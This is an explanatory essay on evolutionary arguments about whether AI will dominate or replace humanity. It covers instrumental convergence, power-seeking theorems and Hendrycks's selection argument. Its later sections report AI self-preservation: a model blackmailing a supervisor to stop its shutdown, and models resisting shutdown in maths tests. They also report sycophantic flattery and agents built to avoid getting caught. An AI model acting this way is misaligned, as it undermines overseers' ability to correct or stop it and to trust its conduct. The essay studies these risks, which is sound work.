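# Evolutionary arguments about whether advanced AI will rise above humanity, and whether that would be a threat

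## What does it mean for AI to evolve, or to become a layer above humanity?

Evolutionary arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) apply Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection to machines, usually to predict whether advanced AI systems will dominate or replace people. They are nearly as old as the theory. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and on 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler traced a line of descent from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* and observed that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants. He predicted that man would in time become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

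Butler compared humanity's future under machines to the lives of horses and dogs under human control. He stressed the threat, calling people the future "inferior race" and ending his letter with a call to destroy every machine at once. But he also thought machines would treat people kindly, as people feed their horses and nurse them when they are sick, because machines would depend on people to build, fuel and repair them. He supposed that humans might be better off tame than wild. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since the same passage claims that meat-eating has on balance made animals happier. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler returned to the comparison through the fictional author of a treatise on machines, who calls life under them "so dishonourable a future".

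Butler saw one weakness in the reassurance, since the dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without human help. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to identify another. Some families of AI systems might help people in ways that slow their own growth, and a thriving human population can then support more AI of every kind. The families that never helped would grow faster, because they get the same support without slowing their own growth. In the model, helping people is an advantage only while people direct their support to the AI that helped them and AI still needs that support.

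### Natural selection outside biology

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (inheritance), and some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differences in fitness). Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, call this the most influential formulation of its kind. Most theorists accept it as a reasonable summary, according to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), although some dispute how general it is, mainly over the role of chance changes.

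*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) illustrates natural selection with lions. A lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate, so a male that kills a rival's cubs can father his own sooner. Males vary in this behaviour, their sons inherit the tendency, and males that kill cubs leave more offspring, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would become rarer. By one estimate, infanticide accounts for a quarter of cub deaths.

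His technological example is the web browser. Browsers differed in speed and features, each release kept most of what the previous one had, and users downloaded some browsers and abandoned others. Google's Chrome spread, while Internet Explorer, which had once dominated the market, reached its final version in 2022. Microsoft built its replacement on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Small advantages are enough to drive such a change. If a variant starts with 1 per cent of the population and leaves 10 per cent more copies than its rival in each round, it will hold about half the population after 48 rounds. That would take centuries for lions, but only a year for browsers, whose makers patch them weekly.

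Fitness here means the rate at which a variant spreads or stays in use compared with its rivals, not its health or merit. The definition includes staying in use because selection may not need reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to offer a proof of concept that a population can evolve through differences in persistence. An AI model that a company keeps running for years while it retires others can therefore count as fit even if it has no descendants.

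Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions because they will differ in their goals and in how well they plan, developers will base new systems on old ones, and some designs will spread further than others. Boudry and Friederich agree, but point out that many ordinary goods on the market meet the conditions too. AI does evolve in this weak sense, but that tells us little, because the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use a stronger sense in *Evolvable AI*. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, whether people control the breeding or selection arises from an open environment. They think such systems may soon emerge.

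"Selfish" also has a technical meaning here. Behaviour is selfish if it spreads a system's own kind at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that steers an ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke does this without malice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the term even to an AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less intelligible AIs, because people thereby lose some control. This usage is broad enough to include useful products that have no ambitions, so selfish behaviour in this sense is not by itself evidence that an AI wants anything.

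Optimisation pressure is any process that repeatedly favours whatever scores higher on some measure. Natural selection, market competition and AI training are all forms of it. In training, software repeatedly adjusts an AI model towards outputs that score better. The measure may be only a proxy, meaning a stand-in for what the people who chose it want, and a system can score well on a proxy without doing what they want. This creates the problem of alignment, which is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers, or people in general, want it to pursue. In the extreme case, a failure of alignment could become an existential threat, meaning a danger that could kill all humans or permanently end their control over their future. Butler's reassurance does not rule out such a threat, because humans kept like well-treated horses would survive, perhaps in comfort, but would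 have permanently lost control of their future.

### Three meanings of "above humanity"

In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI might "replace or at least dominate humans". Replacement and domination are different outcomes, and other biologists have proposed a third.

AI systems could become rulers. People would go on living and having children, while AI systems decided who gets which resources, which rules apply and who may use force. AI systems would be rulers once people, acting together through governments or by any other means, could no longer overrule them or switch them off. Heavy reliance on AI would not be enough if people could still end it without unbearable harm. AI systems could also rule without being hostile. Boudry and Friederich cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem", in which the survival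 of gorillas now depends on human decisions simply because humans are their more intelligent relatives.

AI systems could also become humanity's successors, continuing after humans are gone. In 2023 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, quoted on Oxford University Press's OUPblog, said it was conceivable that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". To succeed humanity, AI would need robots to repair its hardware, recycle old materials and mine new ones, and this whole system would have to adapt as the planet changed. AI would not count as a successor if its data centres failed a month after humans died out.

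The remaining possibility is a larger system with people as its parts. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, describe a recent wave of work on the idea that human society is, or may become, a higher level of organisation that dominates individuals roughly as an organism dominates its cells. Biologists call it a transition in individuality when separate individuals become parts of a new individual that selection acts on as a whole. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets a strict test for humans and AI: the combination itself must vary, reproduce and pass on its traits. A worldwide AI service on which everyone relied would fail this test, however powerful it was, because it would have no offspring. Companies might come closer if AI systems stored their routines and copied them into new companies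 with new staff. The idea remains speculative. Carmel and colleagues end their collection with a paper by Daniel McShea, who gives four reasons to believe that human society has not undergone such a transition and is unlikely to soon.

In the strict sense, a "layer above humanity" is a system, run by AI or made up of AI and people, that operates on a larger scale than individual people and sets the terms on which they live. AI rulers would fit this definition, as would a larger system that includes people, and a single organisation could be both. AI successors would fit it only while people still lived under them.

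### The four arguments

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that AI lacks any drive for power because it did not evolve. On this account, living things strive to survive and compete because selection eliminated those that didn't, whereas a language model takes its goals from its users' requests.

Hendrycks expects future selection to give AI traits that its origins did not. He argues that competing companies and armies will adopt whichever AI agents work best, and that agents that deceive people, gather power and avoid shutdown will tend to spread, even if no engineer wants them to.

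Boudry and Friederich argue that developers domesticate AI, because people decide which systems to build, release and copy, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. This kind of selection made dogs meek and obedient, and it could favour obedient AI.

According to the last argument, humans and AI might join into a larger whole, as cells joined to form bodies. Evolution has joined small units this way several times, and the larger units kept the smaller ones as parts. If the new whole needed its human parts, it would have reason to preserve them.

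Of the four arguments, only Hendrycks's is a warning. The other three are meant to reassure, but some of the writers closest to them still see dangers. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems would pose a grave danger if they escaped human control and competed freely. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeding AI under human control can go wrong. Rainey, who has worked out how humans and AI might form a union, thinks people could end up like mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, which descend from free-living bacteria that became essential to the cell but subordinate to it.

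The reassuring arguments are also in tension with each other. Heylighen finds it reassuring that natural selection has not shaped AI so far. But the hope that AI and humanity will form a larger whole depends on natural selection playing a large part in shaping AI in the future, so anyone who holds that hope has to ask again which drives this selection would give AI.

### Evolution is not progress

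Butler imagined his machines as morally superior to people, free of jealousy, avarice and guilt. Boudry and Friederich trace many early predictions of machine supremacy, and some later ones, to an outdated belief that natural selection pushes life towards perfection. If it did, something better than humans would eventually follow, and intelligent machines would be the obvious candidate.

The biologist T. H. Huxley objected to this belief in the nineteenth century. In an 1890 letter reproduced in *Huxley bites Spencer* (Carr, 2020), he blamed the phrase "survival of the fittest", because many people took "fittest" to mean "best" or "highest". He made the same complaint in *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). Fitness depends on the surroundings. Philosophy Now's *Nature Red in Tooth and Claw* cites his example that if the climate turned much colder, the surviving plants would probably be humbler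 kinds than those of today. In another line of the 1890 letter, quoted in *Jungle versus Garden*, Huxley wrote that selection can even work towards degradation, and he gave the example of epizoa, parasites that live on the outside of other animals.

The belief in progress persists in the view that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs, which its critics call successionism. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a press report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk in 2015 of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and that an ideology presenting humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. This may well explain why the view spreads, but it does not show that the view is false.

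*Why I am not a successionist* objects to comparing the rise of AI with human origins, because humans descend from apes but AI would not descend from humans in the same way. A closer parallel would be chimpanzees who farmed llamas until the llamas became clever and virtuous, gently sterilised the chimpanzees and took over the earth. This objection will persuade readers who care about their descendants more than those who care only that good minds exist, whoever their ancestors were.

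The appeal to evolution fails with both groups because Lewontin's three conditions don't measure worth. If AI displaced humanity, that would show that AI spread better in the circumstances of the time, which is also true of a successful parasite. Someone might still argue that AI minds would be wiser or happier than human ones, but that case would have to rest on evidence about those minds rather than on evolution.

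Pessimists make the same mistake when they infer from superior intelligence alone that AI must prevail. Where people do the copying, a dull, obedient system may spread faster than a brilliant, wilful one. Optimists make it when they expect a larger or more complex whole to treat its parts better. Carmel and colleagues report a general rise in complexity, but only in certain lineages, and complexity doesn't measure how well the parts fare. What spreads depends on what the environment rewards, which need not be quality, even in an ordinary market. Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful as traits that could help an AI product win users.

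## If AI was not shaped by natural selection, why would it seek power?

The simplest reassuring argument concerns where AI came from. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun put it forward in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Animals try to survive, and some try to dominate, because natural selection favoured ancestors that did.
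2. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply any goals of its own.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So AI systems have no drive to survive or dominate, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun support the second premise with examples from animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Both sexes are highly intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference. Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to fight.

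The premises are plausible, but the conclusion also depends on a missing premise, that only natural selection can make a system act to survive or gain power. Most of the dispute is about that premise.

Heylighen comes closest to supplying it, with a theory of where goals come from. A living thing constantly rebuilds its own parts, a process called autopoiesis (Greek for "self-production"), and it dies if the process stops. Unlike a river in a drought, a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water. Natural selection also gave animals internal checks that work faster than selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen thinks an organism's values are built from many such checks.

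A language model has none of them. It produces answers for other people and does nothing to maintain itself. If the electricity failed, the model would stop, and the data centre's staff would have to restore the supply. Between prompts it is inactive. Its goals come from its users, and because developers and customers favour useful systems, Heylighen expects models to be submissive, even sycophantic, rather than domineering.

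This explains well why a model would not fear death, but it is less convincing about what a model might do. Heylighen imagines a model helping a user who is about to be fired. The model digs up incriminating information about the user's boss and considers blackmail. He regards this as an unethical intermediate step that developers can prevent with guardrails, meaning training to refuse such things. But in this example, a system without any drives of its own would have sought power over someone simply because that would help with its task.

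### Survival as a means to other ends

The main reply to the reassuring argument generalises from cases like this. Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving AI systems would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, whatever their goals were. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to a chess-playing machine. If its goal is to play good chess, it should try to stay on, because it can't play once someone has turned it off. He calls such tendencies "drives", but the word suggests a stronger claim than he makes. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he defines a drive as a tendency that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts it.

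The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to survive and gain resources. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any goal. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than people, might want nothing except paperclips, and its intelligence would not by itself make it care about people. Instrumental convergence would imply that even this trivial goal gives it reasons to take resources that people need and to stop them from interfering. Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

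Zador and LeCun can't easily reject orthogonality, because their own second premise is close to it. Stuart Russell therefore pressed LeCun on convergence, in a public exchange about their article that Parlons Futur reproduces. Russell imagined a robot with "no built-in survival instinct" and no wish except to fetch the coffee. It would still have a reason to stay alive, since a dead robot can't fetch coffee. That reason ends once the coffee is delivered, but many goals people might give an AI, such as running a company well, have no natural end.

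Even very simple software can behave like this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a small grid on which an agent collects coins. The game ends after two moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds three more. Agents that learn from reward in the ordinary way often learn to press the button, because a longer game lets them collect more coins. These agents have no evolutionary history and have read nothing about death. Carissa Cullen and colleagues have removed the tendency by training agents to be neutral between shorter and longer games. Thorstad points out, however, that these agents give up coins whenever the longer game offers more.

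### What the theorems prove

A simple example shows why the tendency might be widespread. An agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads only to outcome A, and the right door leads to a room where the agent can pick B, C or D. If we know nothing about the agent's goal, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. The right door is better if the favourite is B, C or D, which happens three times in four.

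With n outcomes behind the right door, the chance is n/(n + 1). If A is shutdown and the other outcomes are the thousands of things a running system could bring about, then staying on serves nearly every randomly drawn goal better. The calculation assumes that the agent knows what is behind each door, that choosing later carries no penalty and that the agent's goal stays the same. The most questionable assumption is that the goal is random.

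Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into theorems. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, actions that move the agent from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure the power of a state s like this:

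POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the largest total reward the agent can expect if it starts from s, with later rewards counting for less. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The average covers all the goals the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose every reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent receives the same random reward at every step. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other place has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of two random rewards.

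The theorems don't depend on rewards being random in this way. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and consider every way of reshuffling it among the states. Suppose one option leads to all the same possibilities as another, under different labels, plus some more. For every arrangement of rewards that makes the smaller option better, swapping the labels gives one that makes the larger option better. The larger option is therefore better in at least as many arrangements as the smaller one.

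For agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future, the result applies directly to shutdown. Nothing follows a shutdown state, while other choices usually lead to many lasting outcomes, so most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules but ignore its usual score, and show that under most other ways of assigning rewards, it is still best not to walk straight into a ghost.

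This refutes the idea that only a machine with animal instincts could have a reason to avoid shutdown. But the theorems cover only optimal behaviour in a finite world that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that developers usually try to specify good rewards. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, later complained that nobody in the exchange between Russell and LeCun had addressed the right question, which was how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system will learn to do it.

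In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the results to trained agents. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have produced the best behaviour in training. In a situation that training never covered, shutdown is again one possibility among many, and most of those goals favour avoiding it. Thorstad rejects the assumption because modern systems carry lessons over to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across one.

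An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), makes a neater objection. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. Real agents might not go, because they see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. If they would go, developers have an easy way to disable a dangerous agent.

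### From a reason to a catastrophe

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw, but still finds little support for Bostrom's conclusion. He does find biases towards keeping options open, leaving less to chance, and keeping one's present desires. To illustrate the first, suppose an agent can take the prize offered each day or wait for the next, and the game ends when it takes one. It will probably wait on the first day, for the same reason that a random goal favours the right-hand door.

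None of these is the same as self-preservation. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can choose a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Roulette can lead to many more choices, so the bias towards keeping options open makes the agent more likely to risk its life. Eliminating humanity might leave an agent with fewer choices, because people's actions constantly create new decisions for it.

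Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Bostrom's argument works only if AI would pursue power, which depends on what the AI would have to give up. Gallow thinks an AI preserving its desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, although Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require even that.

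An agent may want power without seeking all it could get. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a country can seek power without wiping out every competitor, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. They are sympathetic to the idea that AI systems might want power too weakly to seek humanity's extinction. Thorstad similarly says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

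Instrumental convergence therefore gives an agent that plans towards a goal some reason to keep running and to keep its options open. This refutes the unstated premise in Zador and LeCun's argument, but it is not enough to predict a takeover, which would also depend on the agent's other values and on what it could do without being stopped.

### Does intelligence bring good values with it?

Heylighen objects to an earlier step in the convergence argument, the orthogonality thesis. He relies on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and consequences matter to a decision. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, and there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. No computer could examine them all, so an intelligent system has to ignore almost everything. Heylighen argues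 that values direct its attention to what matters.

He thinks language models learned their values, as well as their knowledge, from human writing. If someone asked a model to maximise paperclip production, it would consider machinery and materials. It would never suggest turning people into paperclips, because almost nothing it had read would make that plausible. Developers could try to build an AI that cared only about paperclips, but it would then have no other values to guide it. It could not even finish listing the possible obstacles to its plan, because the list would have to include termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents.

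The argument shows that an intelligent system needs some way to tell what is relevant, but not that the values guiding it must be good. A chess program can pick out promising moves with no concern for its opponent, and a skilled fraudster notices which facts about a victim matter. The clearest counterexample is in Heylighen's own account of evolution. Natural selection produced the checks that tell animals what is relevant, and he says natural selection promotes selfishness.

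The frame problem is also a weak objection to instrumental convergence. An agent can't plan for every conceivable obstacle, but it can still notice someone reaching for the off switch, just as people accumulate money and power without foreseeing everything that might go wrong.

Heylighen has a stronger argument when he says that a language model's values come from human writing, because such values are not a random draw from all possible values. This is a serious objection to the three-in-four calculation and to any forecast based on it. But the values of today's models can't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Heylighen also doesn't think that learning from human text is enough, since he still wants developers to add guardrails and test whether they hold.

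### Motives copied from human writing

There is a second reply to Zador and LeCun. If models take their values from human writing, they might also copy the evolved motives of the people who wrote it, even though the models themselves did not evolve.

Heylighen expects the copying to be benign, because authors usually write what their readers will find morally acceptable, and public documents seldom contain plans for murder or a coup. Yet he also says that an instinct for dominance explains why history is full of wars, poisonings and conspiracies. Histories, novels and court reports describe many people who lie to keep power or kill to stay alive. A model that learns to continue such texts has to learn how those people behave, even when the texts condemn them.

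Human writing also includes stories about machines. Zador and LeCun mention HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that attacks its crew to preserve itself, as a source of public misunderstanding about AI. A model may also learn from descriptions of HAL how an AI behaves when people threaten to disconnect it. Heylighen partly concedes this when he says that nothing in a model's training would lead it to turn people into paperclips, "except perhaps" the commentaries on Bostrom's paperclip story.

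A model can portray a motive without having it, as an actor can. After a model has learned from text, developers also train it further so that it usually responds as a helpful assistant rather than a villain. The second reply therefore shows only how human motives could get into a model, and experiments are needed to find out whether those motives affect its behaviour.

### Tests of whether models avoid shutdown

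In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a test in which, as Thorstad describes it, researchers gave the model Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and had a damaging secret. The model threatened to reveal the secret unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a model can act against its own shutdown, but a single contrived scenario is a poor guide to how often models would do so.

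Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) measured how often models resist shutdown in a simpler setting. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems and, partway through, told each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

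Changing the instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when they added that it should comply even if shutdown interrupted its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

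Researchers at Google DeepMind further clarified the strengthened instruction for three leading models. Resistance disappeared completely when the researchers explained that the models should shut themselves down by continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when the researchers gave a reason for the shutdown, which was that the models would be wiped out and replaced with a more capable system.

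That last result is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, which should have made the models resist more strongly once they were told that their replacement was permanent. Task completion explains the results better, because the models had been told to solve the problems and, as Thorstad notes, had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt them. Grok 4 fits this explanation less well, because it often kept working even when explicitly instructed to let the shutdown interrupt it. It may have given more weight to the original task, which would also explain why the behaviour nearly disappeared when the instruction to allow shutdown was given absolute priority.

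Role-play explains the blackmail more naturally than it explains the behaviour on the maths problems, which gave the model no story to continue. Thrillers often involve an imminent threat and a guilty secret, so a system that has learned to continue text plausibly may have responded to its impending shutdown as a character in one would. The behaviour could still be harmful if it was role-play, because a model with access to a real email account could send a real threat.

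The tests rule out the claim that AI systems have no tendency to avoid shutdown, but not the narrower claim that they have no survival instinct. The models may have avoided shutdown only to finish the maths. But this explanation does little to defend Zador and LeCun, because Russell described the same behaviour in his example of a robot that avoids being switched off only so that it can fetch the coffee.

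The better reasons for reassurance are that clear instructions usually worked and that the stakes were low. Thorstad stresses that the maths test involved a single task, that no model could have caused significant harm in it, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models. He thinks we can learn little from the test about whether an AI would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

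There is a theoretical argument that even an AI not shaped by natural selection might resist being shut down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under certain assumptions about rational choice, an agent will try to prevent its own shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running. Thorstad replies that the proof leaves out how being asked to stop can change what the agent prefers. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be disastrous, so an agent that cares about disasters, or about what people want, would then prefer to stop. This reply works only if the agent cares about at least one of those things, and an AI's lack of an evolutionary past doesn't guarantee that it will.

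## Why might natural selection favour AIs over humans?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition could produce a population of AIs that behave as if they had drives, even if today's systems have none. The argument that AI has no drive for power because it did not evolve doesn't rule this out, since it concerns only how AI has developed so far.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on AI systems because they meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differences in fitness. Competing firms and states will adopt whichever AIs help them most. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish. Even if one developer built an unselfish AI, Hendrycks expects that others would build less scrupulous AIs that outcompete it.

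He has good evidence that the conditions for natural selection hold. Many different models are already in use, and developers reuse designs and data that worked before, even when they train a model from scratch. He expects the variety to last, partly because users have different needs and a group of models is usually more accurate than a single one.

Hendrycks uses the history of AI to argue that competition erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and nobody wrote its strategy. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not foreseen, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. This history shows that competition favoured systems that people understand less well. It is much weaker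 evidence that competition favoured selfish systems, unless any loss of human oversight counts as selfish behaviour by the AI, as it does in Hendrycks's broadest use of the term.

*The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023) offers social media recommendation algorithms as a closer precedent. Companies keep and refine the algorithms that hold users' attention longest and drop the others, so addictive algorithms spread even if nobody set out to make people addicted.

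Hendrycks relies mostly on analogies with animals to argue that natural selection would make AIs selfish. Besides lions and liver flukes, he mentions the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests and uses the time it saves to find food and lay more eggs. But developers test AI systems before releasing them and can select for considerate behaviour, which nobody does with cuckoos. Hendrycks replies that competition dictates what developers choose, but those who defend the comparison with domestication dispute this.

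### How a small advantage spreads

Hendrycks supports his claim that natural selection reaches beyond biology with the Price equation, named after George Price, who published it in 1970. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one round of copying to the next, and nothing in it refers to genes. Hendrycks doesn't write it out, but Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it. In slightly different symbols, it is:

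Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄)(z′ − z)]

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, z̄ is the population's average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average. An individual's fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. The first term, a covariance, is the effect of selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The second term is the effect of imperfect copying. In it, z′ is the average value of the trait among an individual's copies, so z′ − z measures how much the copies differ from the original. E is an average over all individuals, in which w/w̄ gives more weight to those that leave more copies.

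Suppose companies use 100 AI agents, ten of which have weaker constraints. In Hendrycks's example, most agents have the rule "never break the law", while a few have a rule against getting caught. The few have more options, so suppose companies copy them 1.2 times as often. Let z be 1 for an agent with weaker constraints and 0 for any other, so z̄ is 0.1. If each strict agent leaves one copy, average fitness is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.02. The covariance of fitness (w) and z is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and dividing by 1.02 gives 0.0176. If the copies are exact, the Price equation's second term is zero, so the share of weakly constrained agents rises from 10 per cent to 11.8 per cent.

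The ratio of weakly constrained agents to strict ones starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. Weakly constrained agents make up 49.8 per cent of the total after twelve rounds and more than half after thirteen. If a round is one cycle of training and release, which Lo and Zhao estimate takes between three months and a year, thirteen rounds would take about three to thirteen years.

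The second term shows how people could stop the weaker constraints from spreading. If developers restored the strict rule in 15 per cent of the copies of weakly constrained agents, the second term would be −0.0176. This would cancel the first term, and the share would stay at 10 per cent. If they corrected a sixth or more, the weaker constraints would eventually die out. So moderately careful developers could overcome a 20 per cent advantage, but they would have to recognise the weaker constraints and be willing to give up whatever the companies gained from them.

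The equation therefore supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can act on software, but not his claim about what it will favour. If customers avoided agents that cut corners, the covariance would be negative and the equation would describe those agents' decline. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) notes that the equation depends on how the members of one population map onto those of another, and that applying it outside evolutionary biology is not always straightforward. With AI, for example, a model that learned from the output of several others has no single parent to compare it with.

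### Harmful traits without harmful intentions

Hendrycks expects useful AIs to spread, but also AIs that only appear useful. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be correct. When a model knows more than the people judging it, this training can reward it for telling them what they already believe. A model can also win users by flattering them, even if it has no plan to mislead them.

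He also expects selection against AIs that are easy to switch off. Suppose a company has 50 systems that it can remove easily and 50 that it has built into its payroll and ordering. Each year it removes 20 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. After ten years, about five of the first group and 30 of the second remain, though none of them resisted removal. Banks similarly keep decades-old software because replacing it is expensive and risky.

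Influence could spread in a similar way. An agent with a budget and control over other agents can do more for its owner than one that can only draft emails, so a satisfied owner has reason to give it more of both. Hendrycks adds that people may become attached to AIs that are charming or imitate dead relatives, and may object to deleting them.

Unlike instrumental convergence, this argument doesn't require an AI that plans, as long as people keep some systems and discard others. So showing that today's models have no survival instinct doesn't answer Hendrycks. It would be more relevant to show that companies regularly remove systems they have come to depend on.

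Hendrycks says that selfishness in his sense does not always involve self-preservation or seeking power. An AI might sacrifice itself to save many similar AIs, or do better by sharing its resources with them than by hoarding. He also thinks that an AI obsessed with paperclips would lose to rivals that were not. Which traits spread depends on the environment, so his list is a set of plausible guesses.

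His most extreme prediction is that AIs able to rewrite their own values will end up valuing only their own spread, because any other value would be a handicap. Human evolution gives some reason to doubt this. Natural selection gave people desires for food, sex and company rather than a desire to leave as many descendants as possible, and many people use contraception. But AIs may be able to rewrite their desires, which people can't do, so the human case shows only that selection doesn't have to produce beings that value nothing else.

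### Competing with each other, or with us?

In the example of the 100 agents, AIs compete only with other AIs. Weakly constrained agents replace strictly constrained ones, but this implies nothing about how many humans there will be or how well they will live. The title of Hendrycks's paper, however, is a claim about AIs and humans. He turns to that claim after arguing that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions. He compares the abilities of AIs with those of people and concludes that AIs will be both more capable and fitter.

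He argues that AIs would have several advantages over humans. Microprocessors operate at least a million times faster than neurons, so he suggests that an AI could have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second a person has. It could read every book on a subject and work closely with thousands or millions of other AIs, whereas a person can maintain only 100 to 200 meaningful relationships. An AI can also copy itself exactly. People need nine months to produce a child and about 20 years to raise it, and the child inherits only half of each parent's genes.

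AIs can change and multiply much faster than people, but some of these figures overstate the gap. Processor speed is a poor measure of how fast an AI thinks, because a large language model needs many billions of operations to produce a single word. Copying software is quick, but every running copy needs chips and electricity. Hendrycks imagines millions or billions of AI generations in a human lifetime, while Lo and Zhao count only 25 to 120 in a human generation at today's pace.

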